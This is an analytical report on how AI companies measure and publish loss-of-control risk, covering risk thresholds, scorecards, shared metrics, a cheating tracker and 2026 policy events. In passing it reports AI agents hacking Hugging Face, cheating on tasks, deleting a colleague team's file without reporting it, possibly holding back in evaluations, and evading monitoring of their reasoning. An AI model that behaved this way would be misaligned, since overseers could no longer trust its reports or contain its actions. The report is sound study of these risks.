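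Automated research is the only part of Anthropic's assessment where outsiders have been able to argue about a specific figure. Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

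The dispute continued with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said it believed using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. thezvi objected that the central estimate was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said the threshold applies to acceleration it observes or expects, and that it was relying on the acceleration it expected from future models.

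A numerical threshold didn't settle the argument, but it made clear what was in dispute. People can't argue about misalignment risk in the same way because Anthropic hasn't said what would separate "low" from the next rating up.

Outsiders still can't check the figures. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, which may be true. Readers therefore have to trust METR, and Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

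### How can the risk be low if someone at Anthropic fears extinction?

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report concluded that the risk it assessed was very low. One of its two internal reviewers, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

He can consistently believe both. The pilot report was about the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. His personal estimate is about everything that any developer might build in the next ten years, including superintelligence. Suppose the annual risk of extinction from AI is one in 10,000 this year and doubles every year:

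| Year | Risk in that year | Total risk so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 9.9% |

The total risk over ten years is about 10%, and roughly half of it comes from the final year. A company that rated any annual risk below 1% as "low" could truthfully publish that rating for seven years in a row. These figures are invented, but they show why a low rating for current models is weak evidence against a high estimate for the decade.

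The two judgements overlap because Anthropic's rating includes actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and a current model might contribute by sabotaging its successor's training. Someone who holds both views must therefore think that most of the danger will come from future systems themselves, and little from what today's models do to them. That seems plausible while models are bad at covert sabotage, but it becomes harder to defend as they write more of their successors' code.

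A low rating for current models is therefore not enough to settle decisions about pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability.

### What the other developers publish

Other developers' safety frameworks cover loss of control in less detail, and their approaches differ. Many began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put several abilities more closely connected to loss of control in a separate group for further research, without thresholds of the same kind. These included a model's ability to copy itself without permission, deliberately underperform on tests and undermine safeguards. The safety cases that OpenAI now writes before some large training runs are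 closer to Anthropic's risk reports, because OpenAI has to argue in them that the risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses human control more directly. The September 2025 version sets a threshold at which a model is aware enough of its situation, and skilled enough at acting stealthily, that Google couldn't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google proposes to monitor such a model's written reasoning automatically for as long as that works. For models that could evade this monitoring, Google said more research was needed.

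xAI's Risk Management Framework from August 2025 did contain a numerical limit. The company would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. Honesty matters for control, since a model that lies about its actions is harder to supervise, but the limit isn't a probability of losing control and xAI didn't explain how to get from one to the other.

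Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute mentions in its latest industry assessment, along with Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions.

An outsider can't use these documents to rank the companies by risk, because each company checks for something different and a model could pass any one of the checks and fail the others. Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, Google asks whether a model has a particular set of abilities, and xAI set a limit on lying.

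An outside organisation can learn more by asking several companies the same question. In a pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. xAI did not take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without its permission or control. This is much closer to loss of control than what a test of chemistry knowledge measures.

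### What the scorecards measure

Two outside groups graded developers in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute published an index in July for which a panel of reviewers graded nine companies. In August, Guidelight scored five developers on six practices, with a maximum of 5 points.

| Developer | Guidelight's average, out of 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.50 | C+, first place |
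| OpenAI | 2.50 | C |
| Google | 1.50 | C |
| xAI | 0.83 | Fail, seventh place |
| Meta | 0.67 | Fourth place |

The letter grades and places come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which adds that Meta rose from sixth place and xAI fell from fourth.

No company did well on either scorecard. Both put Anthropic at or near the top, but they rank Meta and xAI in opposite order. Guidelight's scores fit totals of 15, 15, 9, 5 and 4 points out of 30, so if it gave whole-number grades, xAI beat Meta by one point on one practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers covered a wider range of subjects and put Meta three places above xAI. Differences this small don't indicate which company is safer.

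The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies a grade for existential safety, which is more relevant to loss of control than their overall grade. This was the industry's weakest subject, with no company receiving more than a C− and most receiving a D or worse. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on studying models' internal workings and reading their written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause.

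The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it has an interest in showing that the companies aren't ready. The grades may still be right, and the reviewers' low opinion of the evidence agrees with METR's view of Anthropic's report. But a D for existential safety, like "low", isn't a probability. It reflects the reviewers' opinion of a company's preparations, and a company with poor preparations might have models too weak to do much harm.

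Both scorecards also grade mainly what companies disclose, although the institute's reviewers consider some public conduct, such as positions on legislation. A company that finds and reports a serious lapse may therefore score worse than one that never looked. A company may also disclose well but have poor safety practices. OpenAI shared the top score on Guidelight's list in August. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, later resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thought that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture, which is hard to grade from published documents.

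## What would a shared risk metric have to specify?

Two AI companies could both describe their risk of losing control as "low", define "low" as below 1%, and still be measuring different things. If Company A put its risk at 0.5% and Company B at 0.8%, the difference would not show that Company A was safer.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published risk | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Systems | One model | All its models |
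| Period | Six months | One year |
| Use | Inside the company | By the public |
| Compared with | No AI | Competitors' models, which carry a risk of 2% |
| Total for all models over a year | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Company A uses four models internally, each about as risky as the one it assessed, so it takes a 0.5% risk eight times a year, once per model in each half-year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes control is 1 − 0.995^8, or 3.9%. Company B reported only what its models add to the 2% risk its customers would run with a competitor's models, so its total is 2.8%, and Company A now looks more dangerous. The totals still aren't really comparable, because Company A's leaves out public use and Company B's leaves out internal use.

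### The components of a common metric

A common metric would have to settle all these differences. It would also have to specify what counts as losing control, which safeguards to assume, how hard to test, how to express uncertainty and who checks the result. The table gives one possible rule for each component. Other rules might work just as well, as long as every company used the same ones.

| Component | A possible rule |
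| --- | --- |
| Event | AI agents keep operating without permission for more than 24 hours after staff try to stop them |
| Systems | Every model that the company is training, using internally or offering to the public |
| Period | The next 12 months |
| Baseline | None: companies report the total risk |
| Safeguards | Two figures, one with the current safeguards and one without |
| Testing effort | The same tasks, tools, number of attempts and computing budget for every company |
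| Uncertainty | A central estimate and a 90% range |
| Checking | An evaluator that the company does not choose, with a right to publish |

Companies would probably find it hardest to agree on which event should count as loss of control. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the subject by academics, think tanks and governments, and found that some definitions cover failures that already happen in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced AI. OpenAI's probability of losing control in 2026 was 100% under the broadest definitions, because its models broke into Hugging Face, but may have been close to zero under the narrowest.

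*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" is the mildest, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels. Its Level 5, which involves large-scale harm with limited options for containing it, seems to fall between bounded and strict, so a company could not easily convert a risk estimate from one scale to the other. Bounded loss of control is probably the best event for a shared metric, because deviations may be too minor to justify holding back a model and nobody could ever check an estimate of extinction against the outcome.

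Safeguards can change a figure just as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety engineers distinguish between the risk before safeguards and the risk that remains after them. Suppose a company estimates a 10% risk before safeguards and thinks its safeguards would stop 99% of escapes, so it reports a risk of 0.1%. If the safeguards actually stop 90%, the true figure is 1%. If the company publishes its estimates of the risk both before and after safeguards, readers can see how heavily it relies on those safeguards.

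Testing effort matters because a company that tests less will usually find less, so two companies could report different abilities for identical models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in real use. In one set of hacking tests, models did up to 59% better when researchers let them use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

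A shared metric would have to specify which part of an uncertainty range counts. If a company's central estimate is 0.1% but its range extends to 3%, it meets a 1% limit applied to the central estimate but exceeds one applied to the upper end. Current rules on uncertainty are still loose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a company express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a grid of likelihood and severity, or as a range of percentages. The code also requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, but Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave it out.

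Finally, an outside check is worth little if the developer controls it. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Possible remedies include pooled funding, rotating assignments among auditors on a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

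Company B reported its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline. Real developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

The main objection is that total risk can rise without anyone reporting a large increase. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a 1% annual chance of escaping control, and each new release is 20% riskier than the last. After ten releases the risk is 6.2%, but no release added much more than one percentage point, so each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than what was already available.

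European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no riskier than the current state of the art. This rule keeps risk from drifting upward, because even a slightly riskier system fails.

Marginal risk is still relevant when a company decides whether to release a model. If criminals can already use a competitor's equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little crime. This argument is weaker for loss of control, because a model that nobody runs can't escape, although customers may run a competitor's model instead. A company could reasonably publish its marginal risk to explain its decision, but a shared metric also needs the total risk.

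### Common thresholds for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what shared thresholds might look like. It proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, the three risks that the main developers' frameworks track, but does not propose a threshold for loss of control itself.

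For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They apply this to ten kinds of cyberattack, for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. One kind is ransomware against large companies, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers assume that there would be 50,000 such attacks a year without AI and that the model would add 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of the extra attacks succeed and each costs the victim $4 million, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model online.

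The result depends heavily on who has access.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, which California's AI law uses to define a catastrophe. The comparison is rough, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and their figures are totals across many small incidents. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to everyone.

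The researchers acknowledge that most of their inputs are their own assumptions. They start from $500 billion a year in cybercrime worldwide, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also ignore the help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the extra harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The estimate for public access stays far above $1 billion in all of these cases, so that conclusion is fairly robust within their model. The estimate for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on guesses about how well companies can keep criminals out.

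Under the proposed threshold, a company would have to add safeguards once its model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network using no more than 100 million tokens. This threshold does not come from the dollar figures. No model completed the attack before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts in February, and then GPT-5.5 succeeded in two out of ten and Mythos Preview in six.

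The hacking test is easier to check than an estimate of worldwide harm, but the two don't match well. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have caught much weaker models than the hacking test does.

The April results show why a common threshold might help. OpenAI's framework already had a cybersecurity threshold, so GPT-5.5's results led the company to add safeguards and limit some access. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold and required no response, although Mythos Preview did better on the same test. Under the proposal, both companies would have had to respond.

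The proposal has a statistical flaw, however. To avoid relying on one lucky success, Anterola and colleagues count the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a 1% success rate would cross the threshold in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and 63% of tests with 100. A company could make a crossing less likely by making fewer attempts, so the number of attempts has to be the same for everyone. The researchers want it fixed in advance but don't propose a number.

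### Why biological weapons have no threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that they could not yet set a threshold. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime by checking it against recorded incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do.

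The researchers found no test that current models have yet to master, that several companies have validated and that covers an attack from planning to release. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest in coverage, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful, but without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether the difference was real. The model may also have recognised the trial and held back.

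The researchers describe a threshold that might be used in future. It would be met if a simulation based on expert estimates showed, at its 90th percentile, that AI had more than doubled an attacker's chance of success. The gain would have to come from help with the practical steps that now stop most attackers, since models are already very good at helping with planning.

Like biological weapons, and unlike cybercrime, loss of control has no record of severe cases. Applying the cyber risk model to loss of control would also be misleading in one respect, because that model gives internal use almost no weight, since criminals can't reach an AI system that only staff can use. But an AI agent with access to a company's training code and monitoring software may be better placed to escape control than a chatbot on a public website. A metric for loss of control might therefore have to give internal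 use the greatest weight.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

Automated AI research doesn't lead to one specific kind of attack, so Anterola and colleagues measure how much AI progress speeds up. Faster progress could make every other risk worse, because defences might not keep pace and new models might be harder to understand.

They looked for a threshold that the three main developers had in effect already accepted. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating".

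Anthropic's doubling, sustained for a year, produces one extra year of progress. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's fivefold speed produces 15 months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the two as equivalent and propose a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months.

They apply it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the trend.

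The threshold is not a reliable minimum, because a company can make a larger gain without crossing it. A company that progressed at five times the trend would cross it after gaining one extra year of progress, but a company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain three extra years and never cross it. A limit on the total extra progress within any 12 months would catch both.

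Anterola and colleagues avoid a shifting baseline by taking the trend from a fixed past period. If companies kept updating the trend, steady acceleration would raise it, and progress might never count as unusually fast.

They acknowledge other gaps:

- A jump in the score might come from more computing power and not from AI doing the research.
- The score may depend on which benchmarks the index includes and on the tools that testers give each model.
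- The calculation looks backwards, because the improvement happened before the new model was available to speed up research.

### When should the measurement happen?

The calculation also depends on the date of release. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model first became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. If Anthropic had waited another 60 days to release the same version of Mythos Preview, the measured rate of progress would have been 1.84 times the trend instead of 2.66.

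Measuring only at release would be a more serious problem for loss of control, because it would miss danger during internal testing and use, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

Suppose a model carries a loss-of-control risk of 0.01% a month during four months of training, 0.05% a month during six months of use inside the company, and 0.02% a month during a year of public use. These invented figures add up to about 0.58%. A metric that started at release would include only 0.24% and miss more than half of the risk.

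Measuring earlier is harder, because before training begins the company can only forecast the model's behaviour from earlier models and its training plans. It could publish a wide range at that stage and narrow it before giving the model access to internal systems, and again before release. It would also have to update the figure after release, because people often discover new abilities in a model many months later.

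### What Gray Swan's tracker can compare

Some common measurements already exist for narrower problems. The cheating rates discussed earlier come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. The company has tested 20 models for cheating and lists the test under "Loss of control".

Every model faces the same 25 scenarios, spread across 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

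Gray Swan has settled several components that developers leave open. It has defined the event as cheating in a run, chosen the tasks, fixed the number of repetitions and done the checking itself. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan also pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. The results can therefore show differences within one company as well as between companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, which tells a customer choosing between them something useful that a general description of Google's safety practices wouldn't.

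But the rate depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its rate in Gray Swan's test was 4.1%. It was the most honest model on CheatBench, but four OpenAI models beat it on Gray Swan's tracker. CheatBench came out before OpenAI's newest models, which may explain some of the difference in ranking. AISI defines cheating in its hacking tests as leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

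The tracker also gives no single safety ranking, because the order of the models changes with the danger being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for cheating.

None of these rates is a probability of losing control. Gray Swan deliberately gives models chances to cheat, so its rates don't show how often such chances arise in real work. The rates also don't measure whether anyone would notice the cheating or how much damage it would do. An average can also hide where the problem lies. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or occasionally in many scenarios.

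A more capable model may be more dangerous even if it cheats less. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because stronger models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. For example, a strong model that cheats in 1% of runs might disable a monitoring system, while a weak one that cheats in 60% may only produce bad work.

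Even so, a low cheating rate isn't reassuring when companies run many agents. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan considers a rate "very close to 0%" the right target, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. If 1,000 agents each had ten chances a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 dishonest actions daily. In a full risk model, a cheating rate could help estimate how often an agent misbehaves. Someone would still have to estimate the later steps, using the methods that engineers apply to other accidents.

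### Evidence before verification

Cotra thinks much of the discussion about verifying companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are so imprecise. She agrees that the world will probably need shared technical standards for loss of control, enforced uniformly, including internationally. But she argues that people can't yet discuss standards usefully because they don't know how large the current risk is, what companies are doing about it, or how well those efforts work. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

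Her solution is to produce and publish far more evidence. Companies should do most of this, but outside investigators can help by working like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to test whether they work. Legal and social barriers between competitors make this hard to do privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have little to gain from faster AI development, could take part on more equal terms. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to hire a friendly one and present its verdict as independent.

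Cotra accepts that evaluators must sometimes remove trade secrets from what they publish. When she and her colleagues at METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they published their methods but not their prompts or code. Publishing Gray Swan's private test items would let outsiders check the scenarios, but developers could then train their models to pass. An evaluator could instead show the items to a few independent reviewers, then publish the old items after replacing them.

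Cotra's argument is a good reason not to enforce a limit on loss-of-control risk yet, but a weaker reason to delay agreeing on definitions. Companies need to know which event and period they are studying before they can collect comparable evidence. The work on biological weapons is a useful precedent, because Anterola and colleagues learned which evidence was missing by trying to produce a threshold, even though they couldn't produce one.

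### Who may decide what risk is acceptable?

Even perfect evidence wouldn't settle how much risk is too much. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers who has the right to make that choice. He imagines that your taxi driver wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and your family. The driver asks for your permission, but Häggström complains that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

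Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since people accept tiny risks whenever they cross a street, but it is hard to say where the limit should be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone implies 8,000 expected deaths, which sounds like far too many for one product. He takes that calculation seriously but doesn't consider it decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh very small chances of enormous harm.

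The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people each choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that nobody should apply such a figure to each model separately. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. Gray Swan's tracker alone lists 78 models, which would imply a 79% chance of extinction at that rate.

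Asking everyone for consent wouldn't work either. If each person had a veto, almost no project that affects many people could go ahead, and without a veto some people would face a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Until then, he says, developers should have to show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks they have failed. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and admits others can contest that estimate, but his point about consent doesn't depend on it.

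In other industries, regulators set risk limits without a public vote on each reactor or aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues note that the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft failures. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Regulators get their authority from elected governments, which voters can replace.

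A government could set limits for AI in the same way, but it would need a separate limit for each degree of loss of control. An annual chance of one in 10,000 might be tolerable for an escape that staff could contain within days, but the same chance of human extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year.

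## Could an agreed figure create political pressure?

The Guardian reported that Tegmark said a consensus figure for the Compton constant, calculated by several companies, would create the "political will" to agree on global safety regimes for AI. PC Gamer paraphrased this as political pressure on companies to comply.

Tegmark's claim is about rules that governments would have to agree on, while the paraphrase is about how companies behave, which could change without any new law. Customers might leave a developer that looked reckless without legislators acting, or the reverse.

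### How a number might change minds

A single company's estimate is easy to dismiss. If Anthropic alone announced a 20% chance of losing control, sceptics could call it marketing or one firm's opinion. That would be harder if OpenAI and Google had reached the same figure, since rivals normally gain by contradicting each other.

A published consensus would also be common knowledge, meaning everyone would know it and know that everyone else knows it. This matters when people will act only if they expect others to. The corporate leaders who privately told Tegmark in 2023 that they wanted a pause had little reason to speak up if each thought few others agreed.

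Finally, customers, staff, investors and legislators could compare the companies and put pressure on the worst. But this doesn't fit well with the first step, because if every company gives the same figure for superintelligence, there is nothing to compare. They would need a shared method that produces different results for different companies.

The argument also assumes that the agreed figure would be alarming. If the companies settled on one in 10,000, legislators might reasonably conclude that other problems were more urgent. The companies would calculate the figure themselves, and most would presumably prefer a low one.

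### When does careful testing pay?

Suppose two developers, Company A and Company B, must each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out. The table shows how well Company A does in each case, with higher numbers being better.

| | B tests | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | 3 | 1 |
| A rushes | 4 | 2 |

Whatever Company B does, Company A gains a point by rushing, and the same is true for Company B. So both rush and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

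Now suppose both companies publish a risk figure, and a company that rushes loses customers, staff or contracts as a result. If the loss is 1.5 points, rushing is worth 2.5 when the rival tests and 0.5 when the rival also rushes. Testing is worth 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so it is now better in both. The same holds for any loss greater than 1 point.

Smaller losses don't help. If publication lowers a rushing company's payoff by half a point, both companies still rush and end up with 1.5 each, which leaves them worse off than before and makes nobody safer.

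The expected loss also depends on how likely people are to react. A 25% chance of losing contracts worth 3 points is an expected loss of only 0.75, so the company would still rush. An unreliable measure weakens the pressure further. Suppose it gives a bad result to half of rushed models but also to 20% of carefully tested ones. Rushing then raises the chance of a penalty by only 30 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 3.3 points to change the decision.

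Customers might also penalise a company only when it looks worse than its rival, so if both rush, neither is penalised. It is then stable for both to test, because neither wants to be the one that looks reckless. It is also stable for both to rush, because a company that switched to testing alone would fall from 2 points to 1. To move from rushing to testing, the companies would have to switch together, and a published figure can't make them do so.

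### The race to the top

Amodei thinks companies can also compete to be safe. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market forces push the others to copy it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

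This could break the deadlock in the example. Suppose recruits leave a company that rushes and join a rival that tests, and that this moves 1.5 points from the company that rushes to the one that tests. A company that tests alone now gets 2.5 points, more than the 2 it would get if both rushed. It therefore has a reason to go first, which it didn't have when customers only punished the worse company.

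The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, which portrays his own company most favorably. In one public case that fits his account, he committed Anthropic on 12 September to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same within hours. But admitting outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that rivals would match a larger one.

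Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In September, he asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, so he evidently doesn't expect pressure from recruits and customers to be enough.

Investors may push against a slowdown. Share prices fell on the Monday after the industry's leaders backed one. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) attributes the fall to news that AI growth might slow. Chipmakers and data centre builders stood to lose business. One morning's trading proves little, but those investors seem to have been more worried about slowing down than about rushing.

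### Measurement and regulation in other fields

Aviation and nuclear power are the usual models for AI safety, but in both, regulation came before the risk figures. US authorities were already certifying aircraft and licensing reactors when engineers worked out aviation's one-in-a-billion objective and carried out the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The figures gave existing regulators something to enforce. Companies also had other reasons to take safety seriously. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, as telling the Associated Press that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

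Environmental treaties give mixed support to Tegmark's claim. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and the measurements are rarely disputed. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Governments acted much faster on the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1987 governments had agreed to cut production of the suspected chemicals, even though researchers were still working out the cause.

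Cost probably explains much of the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change, because replacing a few chemicals is far easier than replacing fossil fuels. AI looks more like the climate case, since a slowdown could cost the leading companies a great deal. The ozone hole had also already formed, whereas the Compton constant is a forecast.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the staff letter

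The events of 2026 are a better test, because political interest in the risk of losing control of AI rose sharply within about ten weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that month, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public.

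The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came about a week after the disclosure. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The letter gave no probability, but it did much of what Tegmark hoped a consensus figure would do. People from rival companies publicly agreed that AI might advance beyond their ability to understand or control it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both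 OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the idea of pacing.

Critics still objected, even though many rivals had agreed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists three objections: that China wouldn't wait, that the companies were acting in bad faith, and that they wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop."

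The two-developer example suggests an answer to Sinofsky. A company that stops alone gets 1 point while its rival gets 4, so an executive might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But this doesn't excuse companies from taking less demanding measures. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

### A resignation and nine hours in September

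Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. It led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

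Coxon's case also shows a limit of the race to the top. Recruits can reward the safer of two companies, but Coxon had tried both and concluded that neither was safe enough.

Percentages played some part that week. Hubinger responded to the resignation by putting the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the thread reminded him of a 2025 episode of his podcast in which he asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk said 10–20%, and Cruz recalled thinking "holy crap" (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*).

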